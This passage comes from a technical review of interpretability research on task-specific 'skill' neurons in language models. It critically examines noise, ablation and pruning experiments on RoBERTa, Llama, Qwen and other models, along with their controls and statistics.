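The third experiment used multiple-choice arithmetic questions from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models. It measured skill by the model's loss, which is low when the model gives the correct answer a high probability. Calculating the loss requires the correct answers, but not labels for the type of question. The tenth-best neuron had a correlation of 0.93 with the loss.

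Zhao and colleagues then read the ten questions on which the top neuron's activation was lowest. All ten were multiplications that could be solved from the last digit alone. One was 56510 times 52373, whose product must end in 0 because 0 times 3 is 0. Of the choices shown in the paper, only 2959598230 ends in 0. When they divided the whole dataset into questions with and without this shortcut, the neuron's activations differed clearly between the two groups.

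Without this last step, a correlation of 0.93 with the loss would have looked like strong evidence for an arithmetic neuron. But a neuron whose activation correlates with success may be responding to whatever makes some questions easy, and it might not predict success on a test where every wrong choice ends in the correct digit.

It is also unclear whether Qwen uses the shortcut. Multiplications may have been easier for another reason, such as wrong choices with implausible lengths. Zhao and colleagues did not change the last digits of the wrong choices, which would test whether Qwen uses the shortcut, or disable the neuron, which would test whether it contributes.

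Experiments on other models make a last-digit neuron plausible. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found that Llama 3 8B does arithmetic by combining many simple rules, such as one for subtractions with results between 150 and 180. Disabling the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems it covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. A small exploratory analysis in *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found a neuron for even results among the components that handle the units digit.

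Zhu, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Trustworthy LLM Evaluation via Shortcut Neuron Analysis*, used the term "shortcut neurons" in studying a different problem, models that have been trained on test questions. They trained some copies of Llama 2 7B on half of the test problems in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and other copies on other data. They then looked for neurons whose activations differed between the two kinds of copy, and kept those where substituting the original model's activations lowered the score of the copy trained on test problems but had little effect on the other copy's score.

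Zhu and colleagues ended up with about 5,000 neurons. With the substitution, the score of a copy that had seen the test problems five times fell from 80.0% to 30.2%, while that of a copy trained on general instructions went from 20.2% to 21.5%. This is the kind of causal evidence that the Qwen experiments lack, although some of the drop is expected because the neurons were chosen for this effect. A copy trained on GSM8K's official training set also lost 6.5 points. Zhu and colleagues attribute this loss to shortcuts in the question format, but a loss of real skill would lower the score in the same way.

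### Gradients instead of activations

In *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2025) scored neurons by how much they affect each possible answer. They shifted one neuron's activation in small steps and recorded the probability of the correct answer. For shifts of up to 2 in either direction, this probability changed almost linearly with the activation for over 90% of sampled neurons in six of seven models. The slope of this line is the neuron's empirical gradient.

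Measuring a slope this way takes about 100 runs of the model, so they estimate it with a formula they call NeurGrad:

score = (∂P/∂a) × sign(a)

P is the probability of a given answer, and a is the neuron's activation. Backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients, gives ∂P/∂a for every neuron at once. The sign factor is odd, because the derivative alone should give the slope for a small shift. The factor would make sense if a positive shift meant moving the activation further from zero, but the only justification given is its fit to the measured slopes. Correlations between the estimated and measured slopes ranged from 0.59 to 1.00 across the seven models.

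For each question, a neuron gets one score per possible answer. In the main classifier, Magn-Probe, each neuron votes for the answer with its highest score or its lowest, whichever was more often correct in training. In another version, each neuron votes by the sign of its scores. A third version, Tree-Probe, feeds the neurons' preferred answers into a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees.

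To test these classifiers, Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga built MCEval8K, a benchmark of 22 multiple-choice tasks in six genres: linguistics, content classification, natural language inference, factuality, self-reflection (such as spotting hallucinations) and multilingual tasks. Each task has 8,000 questions, except one on stereotypes, which has 4,230. The table gives accuracies in per cent for Llama 2 7B on one task from each genre. "Activations" is their version of the 2022 method.

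| Task | Guessing | Prompting | Activations | Gradients (Magn-Probe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named entities | 25 | 36.1 | 45.3 | 49.8 |
| AG News, four topics | 25 | 58.8 | 84.9 | 70.2 |
| Paraphrases (PAWS) | 50 | 52.4 | 82.5 | 81.5 |
| Commonsense questions | 20 | 61.0 | 61.3 | 63.9 |
| Hallucination detection | 50 | 52.0 | 78.8 | 78.3 |
| Multilingual facts | 25 | 60.8 | 62.2 | 63.7 |

Across the four models with results for both activations and gradients, activations did better in 15 of 24 comparisons and gradients in eight, with one tie. Gradients did better on the commonsense and factual tasks in all three Llama models, but by at most 2.6 points. The AG News result also covers the topics missing from the RoBERTa experiments, which used only two of the four.

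The comparison with prompting is less fair because the prompts contained a few worked examples, while the classifiers in the table learned from 1,024 labelled ones. Training on labelled examples can correct a model's misreading of the task. On the stereotype task, the model had to choose the sentence that did not express a stereotype. Prompting scored 10.4% and Magn-Probe scored 51.8%. Guessing would score about 33%, so the prompted model was systematically choosing wrong answers.

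A gradient also reveals more than a neuron's own state. If z_c is the model's raw score for answer c, then

∂P_c/∂a = P_c (∂z_c/∂a − Σⱼ Pⱼ ∂zⱼ/∂a)

The gradient for an answer is proportional to the probability that the whole model gives that answer. A classifier that compares gradients can therefore recover some information about the model's final decision from almost any neuron. This may help explain why even the lowest-ranked groups of 64 neurons predict better than chance.

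### One neuron or many

With worked examples in the prompt, Magn-Probe got its best results on 18 of the 22 tasks with 256 or fewer of Llama 2 7B's 352,256 neurons. Three of the four exceptions were commonsense or factual tasks, and Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga concluded that facts need more neurons. Their results without worked examples don't support this, because the best number for those three tasks was 4 or 16, compared with 1,024 for film-review sentiment.

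Tree-Probe used tens of thousands of neurons on most tasks and scored 100% on eight tasks. One of the eight was predicting the star ratings of Amazon reviews. Perfect accuracy there is hard to believe because reviewers use stars inconsistently. Testing the forest on its own training examples would produce such scores, but the cause is unknown.

A classifier that combines many neurons, even a sound one, supports a weaker claim about each neuron than a single-neuron score does. If 101 neurons are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 98% of the time. A classifier with learned weights can also use a neuron that carries no information about the label by itself. Suppose one neuron's activation is y + n, where y is the label and n is noise, and another's is just n. Subtracting the second from the first gives y exactly.

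When neurons duplicate each other, a ranking of single neurons puts all the duplicates near the top, while a classifier that favours few neurons may keep one and drop the rest. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used such a classifier to predict when a model would give a false answer. Using about one in every 100,000 neurons in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, the classifier was right 81.0% of the time on trivia questions, compared with 61.1% for the same number of random neurons.

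Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, adapted the method to Gemma 3 4B and checked whether the chosen neurons were unique. Of the 22 neurons chosen across three datasets, 19 had an absolute correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron the classifier had left out. When they refitted the classifier to resampled versions of the same data, two selections shared on average between 45% and 69% of their combined neurons.

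## Disturbing skill neurons to see whether performance falls

A neuron can predict a label without helping to produce the answer, so Wang and colleagues also added random noise to the most predictive neurons and, separately, to neurons picked at random, then compared how far the prompt-tuned model's accuracy fell. Later researchers have mostly set activations to zero or doubled them, in much larger models. Disturbing the chosen neurons usually affects performance more than disturbing random ones, but it is harder to show that the effect is specific to one task.

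### The noise test

Wang and colleagues disturb a neuron by adding a random number to its activation, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. They disturb neurons in order, starting with the most predictive for the task, and record the accuracy as the share of disturbed neurons grows. For comparison, they also record the accuracy when they disturb neurons in random order. They average the results for each ordering over five trials.

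On Tweet, disturbing neurons in order of predictivity lowered accuracy much faster than disturbing them in random order, and the other six tasks gave similar curves. The highly ranked neurons evidently matter as a group on Tweet, even though the top two predicted its labels poorly.

Noise in neuron i simply adds εVᵢ to the layer's output. If the noise is independent for each neuron, disturbing a set S of neurons in one layer adds a random vector whose mean squared length is

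0.01 × Σ ‖Vᵢ‖², summing over the neurons in S

Adding noise to a neuron with large output weights therefore disrupts the model more than adding it to one with small weights, whether or not the neuron's activation carries useful information. Even if a neuron had the same activation for every sentence, adding noise to it could lower accuracy, because the noise would push the output along Vᵢ and later layers might respond. The test measures how sensitive the model is to changes in a neuron's output, which is not quite the same as how much the model relies on the information in it.

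The effect of the noise also depends on its size relative to the neuron's activations. Suppose a neuron's activations centre on 1 for positive sentences and on 0 for negative ones, with a standard deviation of 0.25 around each. A threshold halfway between them classifies 97.7% of sentences correctly, and adding the noise lowers this only to 96.8%. If every activation were ten times smaller and the output weights ten times larger, the neuron would affect the model exactly as before and still classify 97.7% correctly without noise, but adding the same noise would lower this to 68.6%.

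Wang and colleagues don't report the typical size of the skill neurons' activations, so it is unclear which of these cases is closer to RoBERTa. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 could also be negligible in one model and overwhelming in another, so scaling the noise to each neuron's own variation would make results easier to compare.

Random neurons are also an imperfect control because they come from all twelve layers, whereas Ackermann and Ohmer found the most predictive neurons mostly in the upper layers. A disturbance in the upper layers passes through fewer later layers that could dampen or amplify it, so some of the gap between the curves could come from this difference in position. Drawing the random neurons from the same layers as the predictive ones would remove that difference.

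### Neuronal importance and related tasks

To compare many pairs of tasks, Wang and colleagues rank neurons on a source task, disturb them in that order, and measure accuracy on an evaluation task. They also measure accuracy when neurons are disturbed in random order. The area between the two accuracy curves gives a single number for each pair, called the neuronal importance of the source task to the evaluation task.

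Here is an invented example, with accuracies in per cent on a two-label sentiment task.

| Share of neurons disturbed | Random order | Ranked on the same task | Ranked on another sentiment task | Ranked on a topic task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 25% | 85 | 65 | 70 | 81 |
| 50% | 75 | 55 | 60 | 70 |
| 75% | 60 | 50 | 54 | 58 |
| 100% | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

For the ranking from the same task, the gaps below the random curve are 0, 20, 20, 10 and 0 percentage points. Joining these gaps with straight lines gives an area of 0.25 × (20 + 20 + 10), or 12.5. The other sentiment task has an importance of 9 and the topic task 2.75. Each figure is the average gap over the whole range.

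The curves meet at 100% because every neuron then has noise, regardless of the order. An average over the whole range reveals little about the first few neurons. A 20-point gap that lasted only while the first 1% of neurons were noisy would add just 0.2 points to that average. A high importance therefore doesn't show that a handful of neurons holds the skill.

In the real experiment, disturbing neurons ranked on SST-2 or IMDB lowered accuracy on Tweet much more than disturbing neurons ranked on the inference or topic tasks. Across the seven tasks, accuracy fell more when the disturbed neurons had been ranked on a task of the same type.

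This is better evidence than the comparison with random neurons, because neurons ranked on an unrelated task also predict that task's labels well and were found by the same search. If noise in any highly predictive neuron were equally harmful, it would not matter which task was used to rank the neurons.

However, the overall comparison doesn't show how large the effect is, because Wang and colleagues convert the importances for each evaluation task to z-scores by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. In the invented example, 12.5, 9 and 2.75 become 1.10, 0.23 and −1.32. Importances ten times smaller would give the same z-scores.

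The z-scores also can't be used to tell whether disturbing SST-2's neurons lowers accuracy on an unrelated task such as QNLI. It could lower QNLI accuracy by 20 points and still give a low z-score if disturbing neurons according to most of the other rankings lowered it further.

### The dispute over selective units

Earlier research on image classifiers had suggested the opposite. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) measured how strongly each unit favoured one class of image, then removed units to see how much each one mattered. In networks that read handwritten digits, selectivity and importance had a rank correlation of only 0.095. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. This negative relationship came mostly from the early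 layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In its summary of the work, DeepMind (2018) concluded that highly selective neurons are no more important than others.

Their selectivity index compares a unit's mean activation for its favourite class with its mean for all the others:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Wang and colleagues suspected that this definition explained the disagreement. They repeated their noise test on RoBERTa, this time disturbing neurons in order of the selectivity index. Neurons with high selectivity were no more important than random ones, as Morcos and colleagues had found, while those with high predictivity were significantly more important on every task.

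Selectivity and predictivity can differ widely, as two invented neurons show. The first has an activation of 1 for one positive sentence in fifty and 0 for every other sentence. Its mean is 0.02 for positive sentences and 0 for negative ones, so its selectivity is 1, the highest value for activations that are never negative. But its activation is also 0 for 98% of the positive sentences, so its predictivity is only 0.51. The second neuron's activations average 5.5 for positive sentences and 4.5 for negative ones, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each group. Its selectivity is only 0.1, but its predictivity is above 0.99.

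The index also suits RoBERTa poorly. GELU can produce slightly negative activations, so the two means can nearly cancel in the denominator. For example, means of 0.05 and −0.04 give a selectivity of 9. Wang and colleagues don't mention adjusting for this, and some neurons may have ranked near the top only because of this cancellation.

So the rerun shows that the choice of measure matters a great deal, but it doesn't settle the dispute about image networks. The experiments also differ in the type of network, the disturbance, and, perhaps most importantly, whether researchers disturb units one at a time or together. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, suggest that redundancy between units can make single-unit experiments misleading, and cite a study in which removing units cumulatively made selectivity look beneficial. The noise test on RoBERTa is cumulative, so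 it largely avoids this problem.

Overall accuracy can also hide the effect of a unit. In 2018, *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* compared removing single units with removing random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of units. Removing a single unit reduced accuracy on specific classes, but it reduced accuracy over all classes only slightly more than removing a random direction did.

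None of these tests can show that a network had to develop selective units. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) points out that removing a neuron after training only tests a network that learned with the neuron in place. Wang and colleagues' noise test has the same limitation, since RoBERTa might have learned to judge sentiment in some other way. Leavitt and Morcos instead changed the training objective to encourage or discourage selectivity. According to *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), their follow-up work found that more selectivity made networks more robust to adversarial attacks, while less selectivity made them more robust to natural changes in the images.

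### Task neurons in Llama 2

In *Does Large Language Model Contain Task-Specific Neurons?*, Song, He and colleagues (2024) looked for neurons in the chat version of Llama 2 7B that matter for one task but have little effect on others. They gave the model five worked examples per task and calculated the gradient of its loss at the marker tokens that separate the parts of the prompt. They kept the 5% of feedforward neurons with the largest gradients (17,613). To inhibit these neurons, they multiplied each one's activation by 0 or 0.05, using whichever value worked better for the task.

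The table gives average accuracies in per cent over eight tasks.

| Intervention | Target task | The other seven tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.8 | 56.8 |
| Inhibit random neurons | 55.3 | 54.2 |
| Inhibit the task's neurons | 13.8 | 26.8 |

The chosen neurons look crucial compared with random ones, but inhibiting them also lowered accuracy on the other tasks by 30 points, a loss of more than half. Song and colleagues describe this effect as minimal. For three of the eight tasks, inhibiting the task's neurons reduced accuracy more on some other task than on the target. For example, inhibiting the neurons for judging cause and effect reduced accuracy on that task to 66% of its normal level, but reduced accuracy on topic classification to 20%.

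The low scores are also suspicious because accuracy on the two-label sentiment task fell from 68.8% to 3.3%. A model that could no longer tell the labels apart would still be right about half the time if it kept choosing one. In the example Song and colleagues print, the inhibited model answers a sentiment question with text about pop stars. It has stopped answering in the required form, so the result is weak evidence about whether it can still recognise sentiment.

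Choosing neurons by their gradients at the marker tokens may have made this more likely, because those tokens help the model tell an instruction from an answer. The model kept most of its general language ability, though. Its perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose from 3.48 to at most 3.68 on a set of general instructions.

Amplifying the neurons gave weaker results. Average accuracy on the target task fell from 56.8% to 54.0%, and the largest gain on any task was 5.1 points.

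### Neurons that help and neurons that hurt

A task's accuracy can also depend on neurons that make the right answer less likely. In *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2026) search for both these neurons and those that make the right answer more likely, using a method called NeuronLLM. They turn each task into four-option multiple-choice questions and score every feedforward neuron with the integral that Dai and colleagues used for facts. Here P is the probability of the correct option relative to the other three, so a neuron that makes all four option letters more likely by the same proportion scores zero.

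A neuron's score is positive if its activation raises P and negative if it lowers P. Li and colleagues make three versions of each question with the options in different orders and add up the scores, which reduces the influence of lucky guesses. They discard neurons that rank among the most helpful for one question and the most harmful for another. Five questions per task are enough to choose 100 "good" neurons and 100 "bad" ones.

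To lower accuracy, they suppress good neurons and double the activations of bad ones. To raise it, they do the reverse. They change only 100 neurons at a time, or about 0.03% of the feedforward neurons in Llama 2 7B, compared with the 5% that Song and colleagues inhibited. The table shows the average change, as a percentage of the original accuracy, over four tasks: recognising named entities, dividing sentences into phrases, judging sentiment and answering commonsense questions.

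| Model | Fall when lowering accuracy | Gain when raising accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 16.7% |
| Baichuan 2 7B | 54.2% | 22.8% |
| Llama 2 13B | 33.0% | 9.2% |

The average change in the intended direction never exceeded 0.7% with 100 random neurons or 0.8% with the 100 most active neurons. Strong activity alone therefore doesn't explain these results, which matches what Dai and colleagues found for facts in BERT.

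In Llama 2 7B, suppressing only good neurons lowered accuracy by 42.1%, and doubling only bad ones lowered it by 44.6%. A search limited to neurons that are necessary for a task would miss the bad neurons. Calling them "bad" may be misleading, because Li and colleagues found that the same neuron can help with one task and hurt another.

The reported figures are somewhat inflated because Li and colleagues tried eleven mixtures of good and bad neurons for each result and reported the best, on a test set with only 100 original questions per task. But they did the same for the competing methods, and picking the best of eleven results is unlikely to produce a fall of 50% by chance.

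As with Dai and colleagues' fact neurons, part of the fall is expected because the score used to choose the neurons reflects their effect on the answer. The RoBERTa experiment is more informative in this respect because predictivity doesn't use information about that effect.

### Units that break every task

Removing a few units from a large model can ruin its performance on everything. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) call these units keystone neurons in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*. They gave each model four prompts, covering general knowledge, mathematics, programming and a multilingual problem, and looked for units that were strongly active on all four. They then suppressed the top-ranked ones. They use "neuron" broadly, to include channels in the attention part of a layer.

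Suppressing 90 of about 1.2 million units in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct reduced its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 71.3% to 0%. Suppressing 90 random units left it at 70.6%. Accuracy also fell to zero on tests of mathematics, programming and multilingual problems, and the same happened in all nineteen models tested.

A score of zero is again worse than guessing, so these models must have stopped giving usable answers. But not all of them lost the ability to predict text. In Qwen3 8B, perplexity on ordinary web text rose only from 15.7 to 19.5, while all four test scores fell to zero.

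In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2026) found even smaller sets, which they call critical neurons. They added noise to a model's input, ranked units by how much their activations changed, and suppressed them from the top of the list until perplexity rose at least tenfold. Three units were enough in Qwen2.5 72B Instruct and in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek trained to reason. Llama 3.3 70B Instruct took seven. All three models then scored zero on seven tests, including factual questions, programming and following instructions.

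Most of these units lie in the down-projection, the step that multiplies activations by V. They appear to be dimensions of the layer's output, each of which combines contributions from thousands of feedforward neurons. In smaller models, suppressing the ten most sensitive units in the earlier steps of the feedforward layer did much less harm, such as raising perplexity from 13.5 to 16.5 in Llama 3.2 3B. So the extreme results don't mean that disturbing three ordinary feedforward neurons would normally break a model.

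Testing units one at a time can be misleading. In Llama 3.2 1B, suppressing any one of the four critical units raised perplexity from 17.9 to at most 18.5, and suppressing any three raised it to at most 24.9, but suppressing all four raised it to about 1.6 million.

### Why zero is an unusual value

Suppressing a neuron removes more than its information about the label. A neuron whose activation is 5.5 for positive sentences and 4.5 for negative ones has a constant part of 5 and a label-dependent part of ±0.5. Setting the activation to zero removes both, and the constant part is ten times larger. Later layers were trained with that constant present, so accuracy could fall even if they never used the label-dependent part. Replacing the activation with its mean would remove only the part that varies.

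Qin and colleagues tested several other values by multiplying the critical units' activations by a fixed factor. The table gives the resulting perplexities on Wikipedia text.

| Factor | Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 5.5 | 8.0 |
| 0.5 | 6.1 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 | 11,940 |
| 0 | 3,850,230 | 21,948 |
| −1 | 25.8 | 126 |
| −5 | 189 | 401 |

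Reversing the sign of an activation moves it twice as far from its normal value as setting it to zero does, but it reduced performance far less. Halving the activations barely reduced performance. Qin and colleagues take these results as support for setting activations to zero, since that has the largest effect. The results are also a reason for caution when judging what a neuron normally contributes, because the effect depends so heavily on the replacement value.

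Performance can collapse even when units aren't set to zero, an unusual value for them. When Ji and colleagues replaced the keystone units' activations in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with their means over a response, all four scores still fell to zero. The model evidently depends on how these activations vary from token to token.

### Choosing a better control

Random neurons are a weak control because most of them matter little. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Ji and colleagues had to suppress about 144,000 random units, roughly a tenth of the total, before every score reached zero. If a search for sentiment neurons picked up a few keystone units, suppressing the chosen neurons would make sentiment accuracy collapse, while the random control would barely change. The experiment would appear to have found sentiment neurons even if none of the chosen neurons had anything to do with sentiment.

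Matching the controls on activity or weight size helps, but it may not be enough. Li and colleagues found that disturbing the most active feedforward neurons in Llama 2 had almost no effect, while Ji and colleagues found sets of strongly active units that severely reduced performance when disturbed. The two studies used different models and defined neurons differently, and Ji and colleagues' keystone search required strong activity on several kinds of prompt. When they instead chose the same number of units by weight size, MMLU accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fell only to 67.6%.

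Measuring performance on an unrelated task tests whether the neurons are specific to one task. If disturbing the sentiment neurons also ruins arithmetic, they are not specific to sentiment, even if disturbing random neurons does no harm. This comparison weakens the results of Song and colleagues. Li and colleagues found some neurons that their four tasks shared, and changing these affected all four. Suppressing the remaining neurons mainly affected their own task, although exciting them sometimes improved other tasks too. The 51.4% fall in Llama 2 7B comes from the full selection, before they removed the shared neurons, so not all of it is specific to the task.

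The unrelated task should also require the same form of answer. Otherwise, neurons that help the model produce a yes or a no could be mistaken for neurons specific to the question's topic. In the RoBERTa experiments, the five two-label tasks meet this condition because they share their label words. Neurons that only help produce those words therefore can't easily explain why disturbing the neurons ranked highest for sentiment lowers performance most on sentiment tasks.

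## Keeping or training only the selected neurons

To test whether the chosen neurons are sufficient for a behaviour, researchers have to reverse the noise and suppression experiments by leaving those neurons working and stopping the rest from responding to the input. *Retrieval and competition* (2026) did this with a protein model, setting every component to zero except a chosen subset and checking whether the behaviour remained.

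Tests of necessity and sufficiency can give different results. Suppose two neurons each add 2 to a model's score for "Positive" when a review is favourable, and the model answers "Positive" if the total is above 1. Either neuron is then sufficient, and neither is necessary. If the threshold is 3 instead, both are necessary and neither is sufficient alone. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves for a simplified model that, without further assumptions, the result of one test does not limit the result of the other.

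Sufficiency also depends on what the experimenter supplies. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) gives the example of a circuit that needs the embeddings of "Nobel" and "Peace", an attention head and a neuron. Copying in the neuron's normal activation is enough to restore the output, because that activation already contains the results of the earlier steps.

### Keeping 2% of the neurons

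Wang and colleagues ran a sufficiency test on RoBERTa-base as a way of making it smaller and faster. In the top nine of its twelve layers, they kept the 2% of neurons with the highest predictivity and held the other 98% at their baseline activations. A neuron with a fixed activation cᵢ adds the same vector cᵢVᵢ to the layer's output every time, so they could delete its weights and put that vector into the output bias:

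b₂′ = b₂ + Σ cᵢVᵢ, summing over the fixed neurons

This leaves 66.6% of the model's parameters. Nine layers of 3,072 neurons make 27,648, and 98% of those is about 27,100. Each has 1,536 input and output weights, so pruning removes about 41.6 million of roughly 125 million parameters, or a third. (The paper's appendix puts the model at 110 million parameters, which would leave only 62%.)

The accuracies below are in per cent, with standard deviations over five trials. The speedups are for a single CPU.

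| Task | Full model | Pruned model | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 91.8 ± 0.5 | 89.3 ± 2.0 | 1.34 |
| IMDB | 91.6 ± 0.5 | 87.6 ± 3.0 | 1.34 |
| Tweet | 70.0 ± 0.2 | 69.0 ± 0.9 | 1.34 |
| MNLI | 76.8 ± 1.8 | 70.0 ± 1.1 | 1.38 |
| QNLI | 85.7 ± 0.7 | 81.0 ± 1.0 | 1.36 |
| AG News, two topics | 98.8 ± 0.1 | 99.8 ± 0.1 | 1.32 |
| DBpedia, two topics | 99.7 ± 0.1 | 99.0 ± 0.1 | 1.33 |

Wang and colleagues call this generally comparable to the full model. That is fair for Tweet and the topic tasks, but the pruned model loses 6.8 points on MNLI and 4.7 on QNLI. The gain on AG News is odd, since it means that pruning eliminated five of every six errors. The Tweet result is the most interesting because the top two neurons alone scored only 56.0%, yet the pruned model lost just one point. This fits the idea that RoBERTa spreads information about tweets over more than two neurons.

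The speedup is also measured against a slow baseline, because the soft prompt adds 127 positions to every input. This makes a twenty-token sentence about seven times as long. A fully fine-tuned RoBERTa without a prompt would probably still be faster on short sentences.

The figure "only 2% of the neurons" applies only to the top nine layers. The bottom three layers keep all 9,216 of their neurons, so just over a quarter of the model's feedforward neurons still respond to the input. Attention is also intact in all twelve layers and can carry information from the lower layers straight to the masked position.

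The soft prompt also changes, because the pruned scores come from prompt tuning on the pruned model. In the instructions for *Skill Neuron*, the code released with the paper, the user starts from a trained prompt, prunes the model and can then train further. Training can therefore adjust the prompt to compensate for the missing neurons.

The largest gap is that Wang and colleagues don't report a control in which they keep a random 2% of neurons, or none, in the top nine layers and retrain the prompt. If either version also scored 89% on SST-2, the result would provide no evidence about skill neurons.

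### A random control in BERT

Yang, Moon and colleagues (2024) included such a control in *SKELETON*. They trained a 20-vector soft prompt, then scored each neuron on 20 examples by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the model's output for the correct answer and taking the absolute value. They deleted the lowest-scoring neurons and retrained the prompt, using the highest pruning rate they found that lowered validation accuracy by no more than one point. They pruned only the feedforward layers, but they also counted dimensions of a layer's output as neurons.

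When half of BERT-base's neurons were pruned, selecting neurons by this score gave better accuracy on SST-2 and IMDB than selecting them at random, but selecting them by activation alone or gradient alone did not. So the choice of neurons can matter even when the prompt can adapt, although this experiment used a different model and a score other than predictivity.

Their results for RoBERTa-base are below, with accuracies in per cent.

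| Task | Prompt-tuned | Pruned, prompt retrained | Prunable weights removed | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 93.8 | 92.8 | 30.0% | 1.18 |
| IMDB | 92.7 | 91.5 | 36.7% | 1.23 |
| AG News, four topics | 91.9 | 90.8 | 61.7% | 1.25 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 67.2 | 67.9 | 58.3% | 1.39 |
| CB (entailment) | 66.1 | 69.0 | 63.3% | 1.53 |

Two of the three highest pruning rates come from MRPC and CB, tasks that the prompt-tuned model did badly and on which full fine-tuning scored 85.1% and 86.9%. On MRPC, the prompt-tuned model may have had almost no skill to lose. *On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Processing* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports that a T5 model with a random, untrained prompt scored 67.0% on that task. The sentiment results are more informative. On those tasks, Yang and colleagues could remove only about a third of the prunable weights before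 losing more than a point.

### Pruning models that write

Writing out a solution asks more of a model than choosing a label. Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, pruned versions of Qwen2.5 that specialise in mathematics or programming. They ran 800 prompts from the model's own speciality and 800 each from two unrelated tasks, reading questions and everyday conversation, and scored each feedforward neuron by

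S = (μ_target − μ_other) / σ

where the two means are of the neuron's average absolute activation per prompt, and σ is its standard deviation over all the prompts. They then deleted the lowest-scoring neurons in every layer, without retraining. The table gives the percentage of school maths problems (GSM8K) or programming problems (HumanEval) that each model solved.

| Neurons removed | Maths, 7B | Maths, 1.5B | Code, 7B | Code, 1.5B |
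|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5 | 84.0 | 85.4 | 62.8 |
| 10% | 92.2 | 82.1 | 79.3 | 45.1 |
| 20% | 85.7 | 68.9 | 65.9 | 32.9 |
| 35% | 57.9 | 22.4 | 43.3 | 6.7 |

Removing the same number of random neurons did more harm in every model. When Siam and colleagues instead removed the highest-scoring neurons, accuracy fell to zero at about 10% removal, and the models often wrote nonsense. The models' answers on the unrelated tasks stayed relatively close to the originals, so it is less likely that the search just found neurons that every task needs.

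Siam and colleagues conclude that a small part of the network holds the critical information for the task. Their experiments support the claim that this part is necessary, but suggest that it is not sufficient, because the larger maths model could not stay above 58% even with the best-scoring 65% of its neurons. Siam and colleagues acknowledge that the score partly explains this result. It measures how specific a neuron is to the target task, so a neuron that is useful for every task can rank low and be removed.

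Removing 30% of its neurons also made the larger maths model fail to end its output properly on 99.7% of the problems, although it solved 68.7% of them. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small additions to the weights, raised this model's accuracy at 35% pruning from 57.9% to 73.8%, and the larger code model's from 43.3% to 68.3%.

In *SelectInfer*, Kabakibo, Schniedermeyer and colleagues (2026) wanted to fit language models onto a small computer with 8 GB of memory. In most layers, they loaded only 70% of the feedforward neurons, made up of the 30% most active on the task and another 40% that were active across tasks. For each prompt, they computed only 40% of the layer's neurons, which were the task's 30% and another 10% chosen based on the prompt. On Llama 3.2 3B, this cut memory use from 6.88 GB to 5.97 GB, and the model ran about 1.5 times as fast as the same model compressed to 4-bit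 weights.

Output quality fell. On German-to-English translation, Llama 3.2 3B scored 34.9 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, when it computed all the loaded neurons and 25.7 when it computed only 40%. The 4-bit version scored 37.6.

To test their choice of neurons, Kabakibo and colleagues gave CoreInfer, an older method that picks neurons from the prompt alone, either the 70% of neurons they had selected or a random 70%. On SQuAD, a reading test, Llama 3.2 3B answered 11.6% of questions with their selection and 0.3% with the random one. The selection mattered much less for Qwen2.5 3B, which scored 35.7% with their selection and 29.7% with the random one. Even the random version beat the full SelectInfer method, which scored 24.3%.

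Removing a third of these models' neurons hurt performance far more than freezing 98% of the neurons in nine of RoBERTa's layers. This is probably partly because the tasks differed, and partly because the RoBERTa experiment retrained the prompt and kept each frozen neuron's average contribution instead of deleting it.

### Enough for the task, but perhaps not what the model uses

If the missing control were run and a random 2% of neurons did much worse than the skill neurons, that would show that the skill neurons, together with the attention layers and the bottom three feedforward layers, are enough for a fairly accurate sentiment classifier. It wouldn't show that the intact RoBERTa uses the skill neurons to classify sentiment.

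One reason is redundancy. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that other sets of components may be just as sufficient as the one tested. This is plausible for neurons, since Cavus and colleagues found close duplicates for most of the hallucination neurons they selected in Gemma. One could check this directly by freezing the top 2%, keeping the next 2% and retraining the prompt. If accuracy stayed at 89%, neither set could be the only place where RoBERTa keeps the skill.

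The other reason is that retraining gives the pruned model a different prompt, so it may solve the task differently from the intact model. Running the pruned model with the original prompt would be a stricter test of what the intact model does, although a low score could also come from freezing so many neurons at once.

The noise experiments show that the intact model is sensitive to noise in its highly predictive neurons. Together with the pruning result, this makes it plausible that RoBERTa uses some of the neurons that Wang and colleagues kept. But these results don't show that those neurons account for most of the model's performance.

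### Training only the selected neurons

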